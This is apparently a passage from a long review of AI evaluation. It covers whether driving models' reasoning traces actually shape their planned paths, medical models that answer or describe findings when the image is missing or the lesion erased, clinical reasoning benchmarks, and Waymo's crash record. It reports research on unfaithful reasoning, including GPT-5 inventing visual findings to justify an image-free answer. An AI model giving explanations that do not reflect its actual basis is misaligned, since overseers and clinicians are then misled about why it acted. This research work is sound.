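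This question matters more to some of the three positions than to others. It hardly arises for a rule-based program such as AUTO-DISCERN, whose explanation is the chain of steps that led to the action. Supporters of learning from broad data hope that putting everyday knowledge into words helps a model choose a sensible path. Supporters of limits care whether a person or a program can use the stated reasoning to catch a mistake in time. A limit on the path itself, such as Mobileye's following distance, works regardless of what the model writes.

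### False traces, idle traces and wrong actions

A model's reasoning trace is false if it misdescribes the scene or what the car does, for example by mentioning a cyclist who is not there. It is idle if changing its meaning would not change the action. An action is wrong if it is dangerous or senseless, regardless of the trace.

Whether a model's reasoning trace is true, whether it affects the model's action, and whether that action is right are separate questions. For example, a car may brake correctly for a pedestrian and mention her in its trace, yet it would have braked the same way if the trace had been about the weather. The trace is true but has no effect on the braking. If a car swerves to avoid a cyclist who exists only in its trace, the trace is false but does affect the action, which is wrong. A reader who can also see the road may notice that a trace is false, but finding out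 that a trace has no effect takes an experiment.

### Replacing "brake" with "accelerate"

The experiment is a counterfactual test. Researchers keep the camera images and the record of the car's motion the same, replace the model's reasoning trace, and have the model plan its path again.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and its model's reasoning trace reads "Brake for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk". The model plans to slow the car at 2 m/s², so the car would cover 21 metres in the next three seconds. A researcher then replaces the trace with "Accelerate, because the crosswalk is clear". If the model followed the new trace and planned to accelerate at 1 m/s², the car would cover 34.5 metres in the same time. If the planned distance is still 21 metres, the trace does not affect the plan in this scene.

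A small change is harder to interpret. Say the new path covers 23 metres. Some models react to any change of wording, so researchers also test a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then need a scale for the result, which they can get by blanking the cameras. If the paraphrase moves the end of the path by 0.5 metres and blanking the cameras moves it by 10, the effect of the changed meaning is

$$\frac{d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}}{d_{\text{blank}}} = \frac{2 - 0.5}{10} = 0.15$$

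where each $d$ is the distance that one change moves the path. The meaning of the trace then has 15 per cent as much effect as the camera images.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version of this test in *CausalDriveBench*, using a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced the model's trace with five others, which called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the trace determined the path, the five paths would have diverged. With NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, they stayed close together, even when the researchers hid both the camera images and the record of the car's motion. Another driving model, OpenREAD, also showed no effect while it had the images. Its paths began to diverge when the images were hidden, and diverged further when the motion record was hidden too.

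This result comes from one scene, and the researchers judged the spread from plotted paths. The light was actually green, so a model that kept going despite a trace about a red light was driving correctly. The result is evidence that the trace did not affect its driving.

The larger part of *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what causes a car to behave as it does, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path (−0.1). The model with the most accurate paths, UniDrive-VLA, came seventh on the questions. Some models also barely changed their planned path when a prompt described a change to the scene and asked for a new path. RecogDrive's path stayed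 essentially the same in 89 per cent of cases, while WiseAD, which did best, adapted its path properly in 49 per cent. Thirteen models are too few to establish that answering causal questions and planning accurate paths are unrelated abilities, but a good explanation is clearly poor evidence of a good path.

### Editing the decision and removing the object

Manalu and colleagues ran the test on four models and measured how far the paths moved. They edited each model's own trace in five ways: deleting it, replacing it with meaningless filler, inserting a decision from another scene, having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or negating the decision with a fixed template. The table gives the average effect on the path, minus the effect of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. The ORION figures come from 799 scenes in one collection and the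 others from 349 driving events in another.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to meaning. Its path moved by about half a metre on average and by up to 2.1 metres at the far end.

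This conflicts with the finding in *CausalDriveBench* that the trace had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5. The larger study is more convincing because it used recordings in the format NVIDIA built the model for, and because an average shift of half a metre would be hard to see in a plot of a single scene. The two studies agree that deleting the trace has little effect. Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 planned almost the same path without a trace, and in the larger study deleting the trace moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. The model can therefore drive without its trace, but a misleading trace can shift its path slightly.

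Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images. They erased the object named as the reason in a model's trace, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new traces no longer mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging because it means the text depends on what the cameras record. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated decision from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed about the same.

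A simpler test compares the direction stated in the unedited trace with the path. When Alpamayo 1.5's trace stated that the car would move left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. For Alpamayo-R1, it did so in 59 of 121. These figures may understate the agreement, because on a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly right within its lane still ends up to the left of where it was heading. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, although editing its stated decisions had little effect on the path. Both results may arise because the text and the path follow the driving instruction that the model receives. In Alpamayo 1.5, the trace has more influence on the path but predicts it less accurately.

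### What determines the path instead

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) found that driving models had mostly learned to continue the car's current motion, relying little on camera images or reasoning traces. The models were trained on about 50,000 samples containing camera images and a text record of the car's speed, recent positions and route. On a test of three-second paths scored out of 100, a model that wrote a trace and one that didn't both scored 92.6, while a model with neither images nor a trace scored 92.9. Removing the text record but keeping the images and trace lowered the score to 54.6.

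The researchers then reversed the sideways movement in that record, so that a car drifting left appeared to have drifted right. In every case they inspected, the path switched sides while the trace still supported the original turn. The trace was right about the scene but had no effect on the action, which was wrong.

These models were small and are now more than a year old. The high scores are also partly due to the test, because continuing the current motion is usually correct for three seconds. Reasoning is supposed to matter in situations where continuing would be wrong, such as when a tree lies across the lane.

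Even if a model's stated reasoning has no effect on the path it plans, its everyday knowledge still might. Alpamayo's path network does not rely on the stated reasoning alone, so knowledge learned from text could affect the path without appearing in that reasoning. In that case, the stated reasoning would not be evidence that the knowledge had affected the path. After an incident like those in Waymo's recalls, an engineer who mistook stated reasoning that had no effect for the cause could repair the wrong part of the system.

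### Training the reasoning to match the action

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes, and found that its paths often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then tried to strengthen the connection between stated reasoning and action.

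They therefore trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to make five checks on each output. It checks that the description fits the camera image, that the justification follows from the description, and that the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification. It then compares the path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. The critic learned from labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written, which matched the majority view of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward for the driving model was

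$$-\,\text{path error} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \log c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the critic's probability that the output passes check $k$. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.7, so a single clear contradiction is costly.

The researchers trained the models on American roads and tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | Average path error | Outputs that passed all five checks |
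|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Judge that compares the trace with an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Training with Pinocchio raised the path error by almost 4 per cent compared with a reward for the path alone, although Foutter and colleagues put the increase at about 5 per cent. NVIDIA's path error had fallen when it added a reward for agreement between trace and path, but NVIDIA was comparing against a model rewarded only for its trace. Rewarding consistency seems to make a model slightly less accurate than training it for accuracy alone.

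Rewarding a model for agreement between its reasoning and its actions may weaken it in other ways. Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 36.9 per cent of the questions in *CausalDriveBench* correctly, against 70.6 per cent for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family on which NVIDIA built it. Chembu and colleagues suspect the reward is responsible, because it may discourage explanations that do not fit ordinary driving. They based this on three models and did not retrain any of them to check. Alpamayo also scored below chance, which suggests that part of the gap comes from a bias towards certain answers or from answers the software could not read.

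The Pinocchio team hoped that faithful reasoning would help most in rare situations. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire in the road, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio included the hazard in its reasoning, planned a suitable path and connected the two in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded suitably to the hazard in 21 scenes and its reasoning did so in 12, so both would have been suitable in about four scenes even if they were unrelated. The count of five is weak evidence that the reasoning guided the path, although it also required the reasoning to connect the hazard with the manoeuvre.

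High consistency between a model's reasoning trace and its path would not show that the trace determines the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check while computing its path without using the trace. Training of this kind can make traces more accurate without giving them more influence over the path. To find out whether it does both, researchers would have to replace the trained model's traces and see whether its paths change.

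### Diagnosis after the image is gone

In medicine, researchers have mostly tested whether a model's answer depends on the image it is given. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on one set and only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on the other.

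Some of those questions give away the diagnosis in the text, so the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3 per cent right with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Three other models did about as well without the image. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 3.4 per cent, because it usually refused to answer, which was the sensible response.

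The answer options apparently helped the models. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20 per cent. GPT-5 also produced a convincing account of visual findings when asked to justify an answer it had given without an image, so its explanation could be false even when its answer was right.

The instructions told the models to reply only with an option, so a guess was not unreasonable. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, open questions about images without supplying the images or any further instructions. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro had to make a diagnosis from a missing image, it tended to name serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma,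 so a failed upload could produce an urgent false alarm.

On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those written with the X-ray in view. A high score or a detailed reasoning trace therefore cannot show that a model used the image.

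The newest models have partly overcome this problem. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including versions of Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. None of the models reported a finding on a blank image. The researchers then erased only the lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and filled the gap with plausible tissue, much as the driving researchers had erased a truck. The models still reported the missing lesion in 41 to 62 per cent of 219 images.

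As a control, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. The models stopped reporting the lesion 27 to 47 percentage points more often after it was erased than after the control edit. So they use the visible lesion, but erasing it often does not change their answer. Some erasures were imperfect, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they reviewed. On those 20, the models still reported the lesion 43 per cent of the time.

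These medical experiments change the image, not the reasoning trace, so they can show that an answer is unfounded or an explanation is false, but not whether the explanation influenced the answer.

### Why training allows it, and what a remedy costs

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the quantity that training makes small. They compare the lowest average loss a model can reach with and without using the image:

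$$L_{\text{without image}} - L_{\text{with image}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the model has the question $Q$. Suppose a training set asks whether a colonoscopy image contains a polyp, and the image always shows the answer. Using the image lowers the loss by 0.69 if half the answers are yes, but by only 0.33 if nine in ten are, so training then gives the model a weaker push to use the image. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

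A similar explanation fits the driving results. The car's recent motion and the camera images already predict most of the path, so training does little to make the predicted path depend on the stated reasoning.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained them to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong. Across ten models, the rate of unfounded answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind that didn't belong to the question, such as another patient's X-ray.

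The remedy also made models refuse some valid images. Across four training runs, one model wrongly refused between 3.5 and 25 per cent of them. Gurram and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a small model on images with erased lesions. On new collections, it reported only 8 per cent of the erased lesions, but it also recognised just 48 per cent of the real ones, compared with 74 per cent for a Gemini 4 model. A radiologist who sees an unnecessary refusal at least knows to look at the image, but gets no such warning when the model misses a lesion.

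## Whether better test scores carry over to real patients

Image-removal tests show that a model can pass a medical exam while ignoring some of the evidence, so a better exam score does not guarantee better decisions about patients. The best-known exam, MedQA, draws its questions from the US medical licensing examination and no longer distinguishes between strong models. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, was still first with 96.5 per cent in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a ranking last updated in April. Vals AI has stopped running the exam on new models because scores have levelled off.

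The same model, o1, got fewer than half the answers right when researchers wrote questions for which the habitual answer is wrong. Later models have done much better on those questions, and this is the clearest measured gain in medical reasoning.

### Questions with a misleading cue

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced mARC, the set of 100 questions that Shidara and colleagues later used to study deferral. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a method that has worked before keeps a person from seeing a better one. Some pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion, such as a patient on blood thinners who cannot have a brain bleed because the patient has no brain. Others leave out essential information, so the right response is to find out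 more. Still others give a test result that would be alarming in most people but not in the patient described. The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

In one test question, a patient has lived his whole life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He appears to be asleep, with a pulse of 40 and a blood pressure of 75/59. GPT-4o recommended norepinephrine, a powerful drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer was to try to wake him.

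The question that o1 got wrong concerns a four-year-old boy who was born without a left arm and lost his right arm below the elbow a month ago. He arrives in the emergency department with broken legs after a car crash. An experienced nurse has measured his blood pressure on his right arm as 55/30, which is dangerously low. His mouth is dry, and he says his arms and legs hurt. The options are to shock his heart into a normal rhythm, recheck his blood pressure on his forehead, put a broken arm in a cast, give him fluids through a drip, or send him home.

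Kim and colleagues report that o1 chose to repeat the blood pressure measurement on the boy's forehead. Its reasoning correctly treated a reading from an amputated arm as probably unreliable, then followed the usual rule of repeating a doubtful measurement. The forehead was the only site on offer, and o1 justified it with a false claim that special children's cuffs exist for the forehead. It also failed to account for the fact that a cuff goes around the upper arm, which this boy still has. The reading did not need to be checked first anyway, because a child with a dry mouth needs fluids whether or not his blood pressure is really that low. Most adults have had their blood pressure taken and would find the forehead absurd, so this is a failure of common sense in the ordinary meaning.

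In that first study, o1 averaged 48 per cent and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 52 per cent. Five physicians averaged 66 per cent, significantly better than any model. In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported a score of 75 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus. Its score and those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' score. GPT-5.1 answered the forehead question correctly, rejecting the pointless measurement and choosing to treat the boy according to his condition.

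The best score by a model rose by more than 20 points in about a year, far too much to be noise. The comparison with physicians is less certain. Only five physicians took part, so the average for similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 75 per cent. They also had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, while the researchers ran the reasoning models at their highest effort. The questions and answers have been public since February 2025, so some later models may have trained on them, and neither study rules this out.

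Kim and colleagues checked whether the questions were faulty. Of the 20 that most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 consistently answered nine correctly and eight incorrectly. They argued that its answers would have varied if the questions were ambiguous. That is a reasonable argument against ambiguity, but a wrong answer key would also make a good model look consistently wrong. The researchers therefore read the eight questions that both the model and most physicians had missed, and found no systematic flaw.

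### When the right answer is missing

A doctor whose diagnosis is not on a list of options should say so. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. Llama 3.3 went from 55 right answers to 29, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and DeepSeek-R1 from 63 to 57. The other three models lost between 18 and 25 answers each, though the article's text and table don't match on which model lost how many. The two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, which fits the mARC results. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted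 that the test left out the newest reasoning models of the time, which might have done better.

Bedi and colleagues took the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but it could also reflect how exams are written. Exam writers seldom make "none of these" the right answer, so a model may avoid it even when it has the medical knowledge to answer correctly. Medical students might do the same. No physicians took the altered questions, so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

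Later tests have found the same weakness. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which did not list the correct diagnosis. When "None of the above" was available, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only four of those 18 cases, but never in the other 52, where it would have been wrong. Another model, Laya, chose it in nine of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52. Laya was picking the option almost indiscriminately, which shows why a test of this kind has to count wrong choices of the option as well as correct ones.

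Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, with 2,382 questions and 23 models. Most of the models had trouble recognising that the right answer was missing. However, the researchers made every model answer without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning seemed to protect DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in 2025, so this result doesn't show whether the strongest reasoning models still have the problem.

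Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, removed all the answer options. The average accuracy of 14 models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and the two models specialised for medicine fell the most. The researchers also showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests that some of the questions were in their training data. But they were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably explains little of their high scores.

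Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the exam format. A question that asks for the best of four treatments may have several reasonable answers without the list, and a language model graded the responses. But patients do not come with a list of options, so the lower figure probably better predicts how a model would do in a clinic.

### Hard cases from real practice

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 cases based on real patients rather than on exam questions. Most of the patients had bone or joint problems. The systems received a short description of each case, nearly always with an X-ray or other image. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. An open answer passed only if acting on it would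 be acceptable care, and a multiple-choice answer needed both the right option and sound reasoning.

The seven systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21 per cent. The best two passed eight cases each and the worst two passed five each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were eleven cases that no system passed and only one that all seven passed.

In one published case, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but given the same X-ray, some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders considered entirely unnecessary. None of the seven systems passed. Across all the cases, no system expressed doubt or asked for a better image in any case it failed.

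Sharma and colleagues chose only cases with a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss, and they warn against reading the high failure rate as an everyday error rate. Many of the failures came from misreading an image. Missing a hairline fracture shows poor perception rather than a lack of common sense, since most adults would miss it too.

The case most relevant to common sense had no image. It described symptoms that sounded alarming but were harmless, and it included the explanation. Six of the seven systems recommended the same investigation for serious disease. The result resembles the NHS medication review, where a model had the relevant fact and did not use it, but it comes from only one case.

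Sharma and colleagues say a surgical trainee should be able to handle the ClinEdge cases, but they did not test any trainees or other physicians. The physicians on the panel checked cases and grades with the correct answers available, which is much easier than solving the cases. A pass rate of 21 per cent would be damning if trainees passed 90 per cent of the cases, but much less so if they passed 40 per cent. The researchers plan to add a comparison with physicians. They also disclose that they may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept secret, which gives them a financial interest in the test being seen as hard.

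Six of the patients' problems appeared twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one. This produced 42 pairs of verdicts, and in 16 of them (38 per cent) a system passed one version and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues attribute these differences to the format. In an open answer, a system can pass by listing every reasonable option, whereas a multiple-choice question requires it to choose. But the choices provided can also include an injury that the system would otherwise have missed.

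Chance may also have contributed, because each system answered each version only once, and the researchers noticed that a system sometimes answered the same case differently on another day. The systems passed eight of the 42 multiple-choice versions and 12 of the 42 open ones. If the two results in each pair were unrelated, about 15 pairs would be expected to differ, and 16 did. In this small sample, then, passing one version of a case barely predicted passing the other. A hospital that had tested a system in one format would have learned little about how it would handle the same patient in the other.

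In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. A doctor who checks one system's advice against another's may therefore get the same mistake twice.

### Chest pain in the emergency department

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, did test physicians. They built a diagnostic exercise from the records of 9,302 chest-pain visits to a Boston emergency department. As in Microsoft's test on published cases, the model pays for one test at a time and decides when to stop. Here it starts with what staff knew when the patient arrived, and each test result comes from that patient's record. Another language model scores the model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the one in the hospital's discharge notes, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

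The researchers ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of these visits. Even the most accurate was right only about half the time. In 139 of the visits the patient had a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta, and the models missed between 24 and 45 per cent of these conditions. The most accurate model missed 30 per cent, more than at least one less accurate model.

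Four emergency physicians in China then worked through the same set, dividing the patients among themselves. The researchers discarded answers that took less than 30 seconds or involved no examination, which left 307 visits. The table compares the physicians with three of the models on those visits.

| | Average score (1 to 5) | Dangerous conditions missed | Typical cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
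| Qwen3.8-27B (highest score) | 3.41 | 24.8% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (fewest missed) | 3.21 | 22.4% | $379 |
| Lingshu-32B (a medical model) | 2.68 | 49.6% | $123 |
| Four physicians | 2.70 | 33.6% | $613 |

The best models scored higher than the physicians, missed fewer dangerous conditions and spent less. But the physicians read machine-translated records from a foreign health system, used unfamiliar software and wrote their diagnoses in Chinese. Individual physicians' miss rates ranged from 26 to 50 per cent. Wu and colleagues call the comparison a first step and plan a larger one, with physicians at several hospitals working in their own language.

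Experienced doctors also had a high failure rate on this test, so a high failure rate on such a test is weak evidence against a model. The results do not establish that these models are as good as emergency physicians. The models and the doctors tested had to work from a record, while the doctors who treated these patients could look at them, talk to them and order any test they wanted. In the exercise, a reasonable test produced no result if the original team had not ordered it.

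Some of the models' behaviour lacked basic common sense. When the software returned no result for a test, several models ordered it again, and some kept doing so until they reached the 20-step limit. In the episodes where Hulu-Med, a medical model, hit that limit, two-thirds of its steps were repeat orders for tests that did not exist.

Avoiding other failures required medical knowledge. Troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, may not rise until hours after a heart attack begins, so doctors measure it more than once. When the models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one of the three available troponin results. They also tended to treat a normal result as ruling out heart trouble altogether.

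### Asking for the decisive fact

Every chest-pain model did considerably better when the researchers gave it the complete record. Most gained only two-fifths to four-fifths as much when they had to choose the tests themselves. Other studies have found similar gaps, including the viva-style examinations of Chiu and colleagues. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models on 29 published cases. With all the information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time. Early in the case, they failed to produce an adequate list of diseases worth considering more than 80 per cent of the time. The newest models tested included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are now old, and medical students graded the answers.

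In *From Hindsight to Foresight*, Ling (2026) investigated where the information gets lost, using 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the full record, so a lack of medical knowledge could not explain a failure. The model then started from the patient's first description and requested one fact at a time. For comparison, it read the whole case without being told the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts, and a fresh run of the model diagnosed the case from those facts alone.

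| Requests or chosen facts | Correct when the model had to ask | Correct with facts chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The model was thus much more accurate with three well-chosen facts than after a dozen requests. Only 59 per cent of requests produced a new fact. Another 25 per cent returned something the model already had, and 16 per cent matched nothing in the record. But wasted requests explain only part of the gap. When Ling compared equal numbers of facts, accuracy was still 63.0 per cent with the facts chosen afterwards, against 33.1 per cent with those the model had obtained. The wording of the requests does not explain the gap either, since accuracy was no better when the model could choose from a menu.

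Ling then took cases that the model had got wrong and added the most useful fact that the model had not requested. This corrected the diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case did, so the model could use the decisive fact when it was supplied.

The gap overstates how badly the model asked, because anyone can pick the decisive result after seeing it. If a patient's symptoms fit ten diseases equally well and a separate test would confirm each one, a perfect doctor limited to three tests will find the right one 30% of the time. Someone who has read all ten results will pick it every time, which leaves a gap of 70 percentage points even though the doctor made no mistakes. Ling accepts that some of the measured gap is unavoidable, and did not test how well physicians ask under the same conditions.

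Repeated requests are better evidence of a real fault, because a person can avoid asking twice without knowing what the answer will be. But some repeats may come from the software, which returned at most one fact per request and could have answered a sensible follow-up question with the same fact as before. It is unclear which model produced the main results, since the main text names GPT-5.5 and the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2, an older model. The gap did appear in all four models that Ling tested on a smaller set of 59 cases, though for one it could have been due to chance.

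On a separate set of 200 cases, a method designed to seek out missing information raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points over ordinary questioning.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some failures in these tests may not be due to the model. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) cut published reports of unusual cases into stages and asked models what should come next. A language model marked answers correct if they matched the report. The researchers' own best model scored about 67 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol about 61 per cent.

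They then looked at why their model had failed. In one case, a patient already known to have a rare bone and muscle disorder had a painless lump beside the knee, and the model suggested an MRI scan. The doctors in the report had started with an X-ray and an ultrasound and ordered an MRI later, so the model's answer counted as wrong. In other cases, the expected answer was a detail that nobody could have predicted, or did not address the question. Clear clinical errors made up 2 per cent of all the model's decisions, or about one in 16 of its failures. None of its failures on questions about what to do next was a clear clinical error.

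That figure is almost certainly too low. A language model sorted the failures and was told not to call one a clinical error if in doubt. The sorting covered only one model's failures, and no clinician checked it. The grading was also unstable. When GPT-5.6 graded the same answers, it disagreed with the original grader on about one in five, and the tested model's score fell from 67 to 58 per cent. The MRI case is still convincing by itself, because both sequences of tests were reasonable.

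Faulty answer keys probably affect the chest-pain study more than ClinEdge. The chest-pain study relied on discharge diagnoses, which can be wrong or depend on later findings, and this may also explain some of the physicians' low scores. In ClinEdge, physicians judged whether each open answer would have been acceptable care, so a sensible alternative to the original treatment could pass, though the multiple-choice cases still had a single correct option. Repeatedly ordering the same unavailable test and placing one fracture in two different bones are mistakes even if the answer key is wrong.

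### Which abilities have improved

The evidence for improvement is strongest for written cases that contain the necessary facts. Models recall medical knowledge at least as well as the exams can measure, and the best are now much less likely to follow a misleading cue. The mARC result is stronger evidence of progress than a high exam score because earlier models failed the same questions, often in ways that any adult would notice. It suggests that training models to reason has given them some of the flexibility that critics said they lacked. It is still unknown how much of that flexibility they show with real patients, when the misleading cue is buried in years of records.

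There is much less evidence that models have become good at noticing that no available answer fits, choosing what to find out next, or reading an image with more than one abnormality. Nobody has tracked these abilities over time on a fixed set of cases, as the two mARC studies did for misleading cues. ClinEdge and the chest-pain study each tested models once, so they cannot show that progress has stalled. Newer models generally did better in both the chest-pain study and the Mass General Brigham study, which suggests some progress. But in November, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the mARC researchers, still wrote in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models do well on specialty exams and underperform in complex medical reasoning.

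The comparison with physicians is just as incomplete. Doctors answered the mARC questions in a hurry, read the chest-pain cases in translation, and were not tested on the ClinEdge cases. A model may already be better than many doctors at some of these tasks, but no one has measured this properly.

When a doctor has already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings, a model used in a clinic works under conditions close to those in which test scores have risen. But if the model has to take the history and order the tests itself, the result depends on whether it can ask for the right facts, and the evidence that it can is much weaker.

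## How to test such systems for safety

Medical exams and published cases test a system only on situations that somebody chose. Road records do not have this limit, and Waymo's record is now long enough to show a good deal about ordinary driving.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. It bases the estimate on police records from the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

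| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

One can calculate the intervals from the number of crashes by treating the human benchmark as exact. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Three crashes could occur by chance if the long-run average were anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1 to 15 per cent of 58.

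The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own. Smart Cities Dive gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found in the study itself, *Rise of the machines* (2026), that the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

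The results differ by city. IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is also more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix (6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.95), although its own cars have similar rates in both cities. The reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how it adjusts the benchmark for the city's more dangerous streets.

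### Is the comparison fair?

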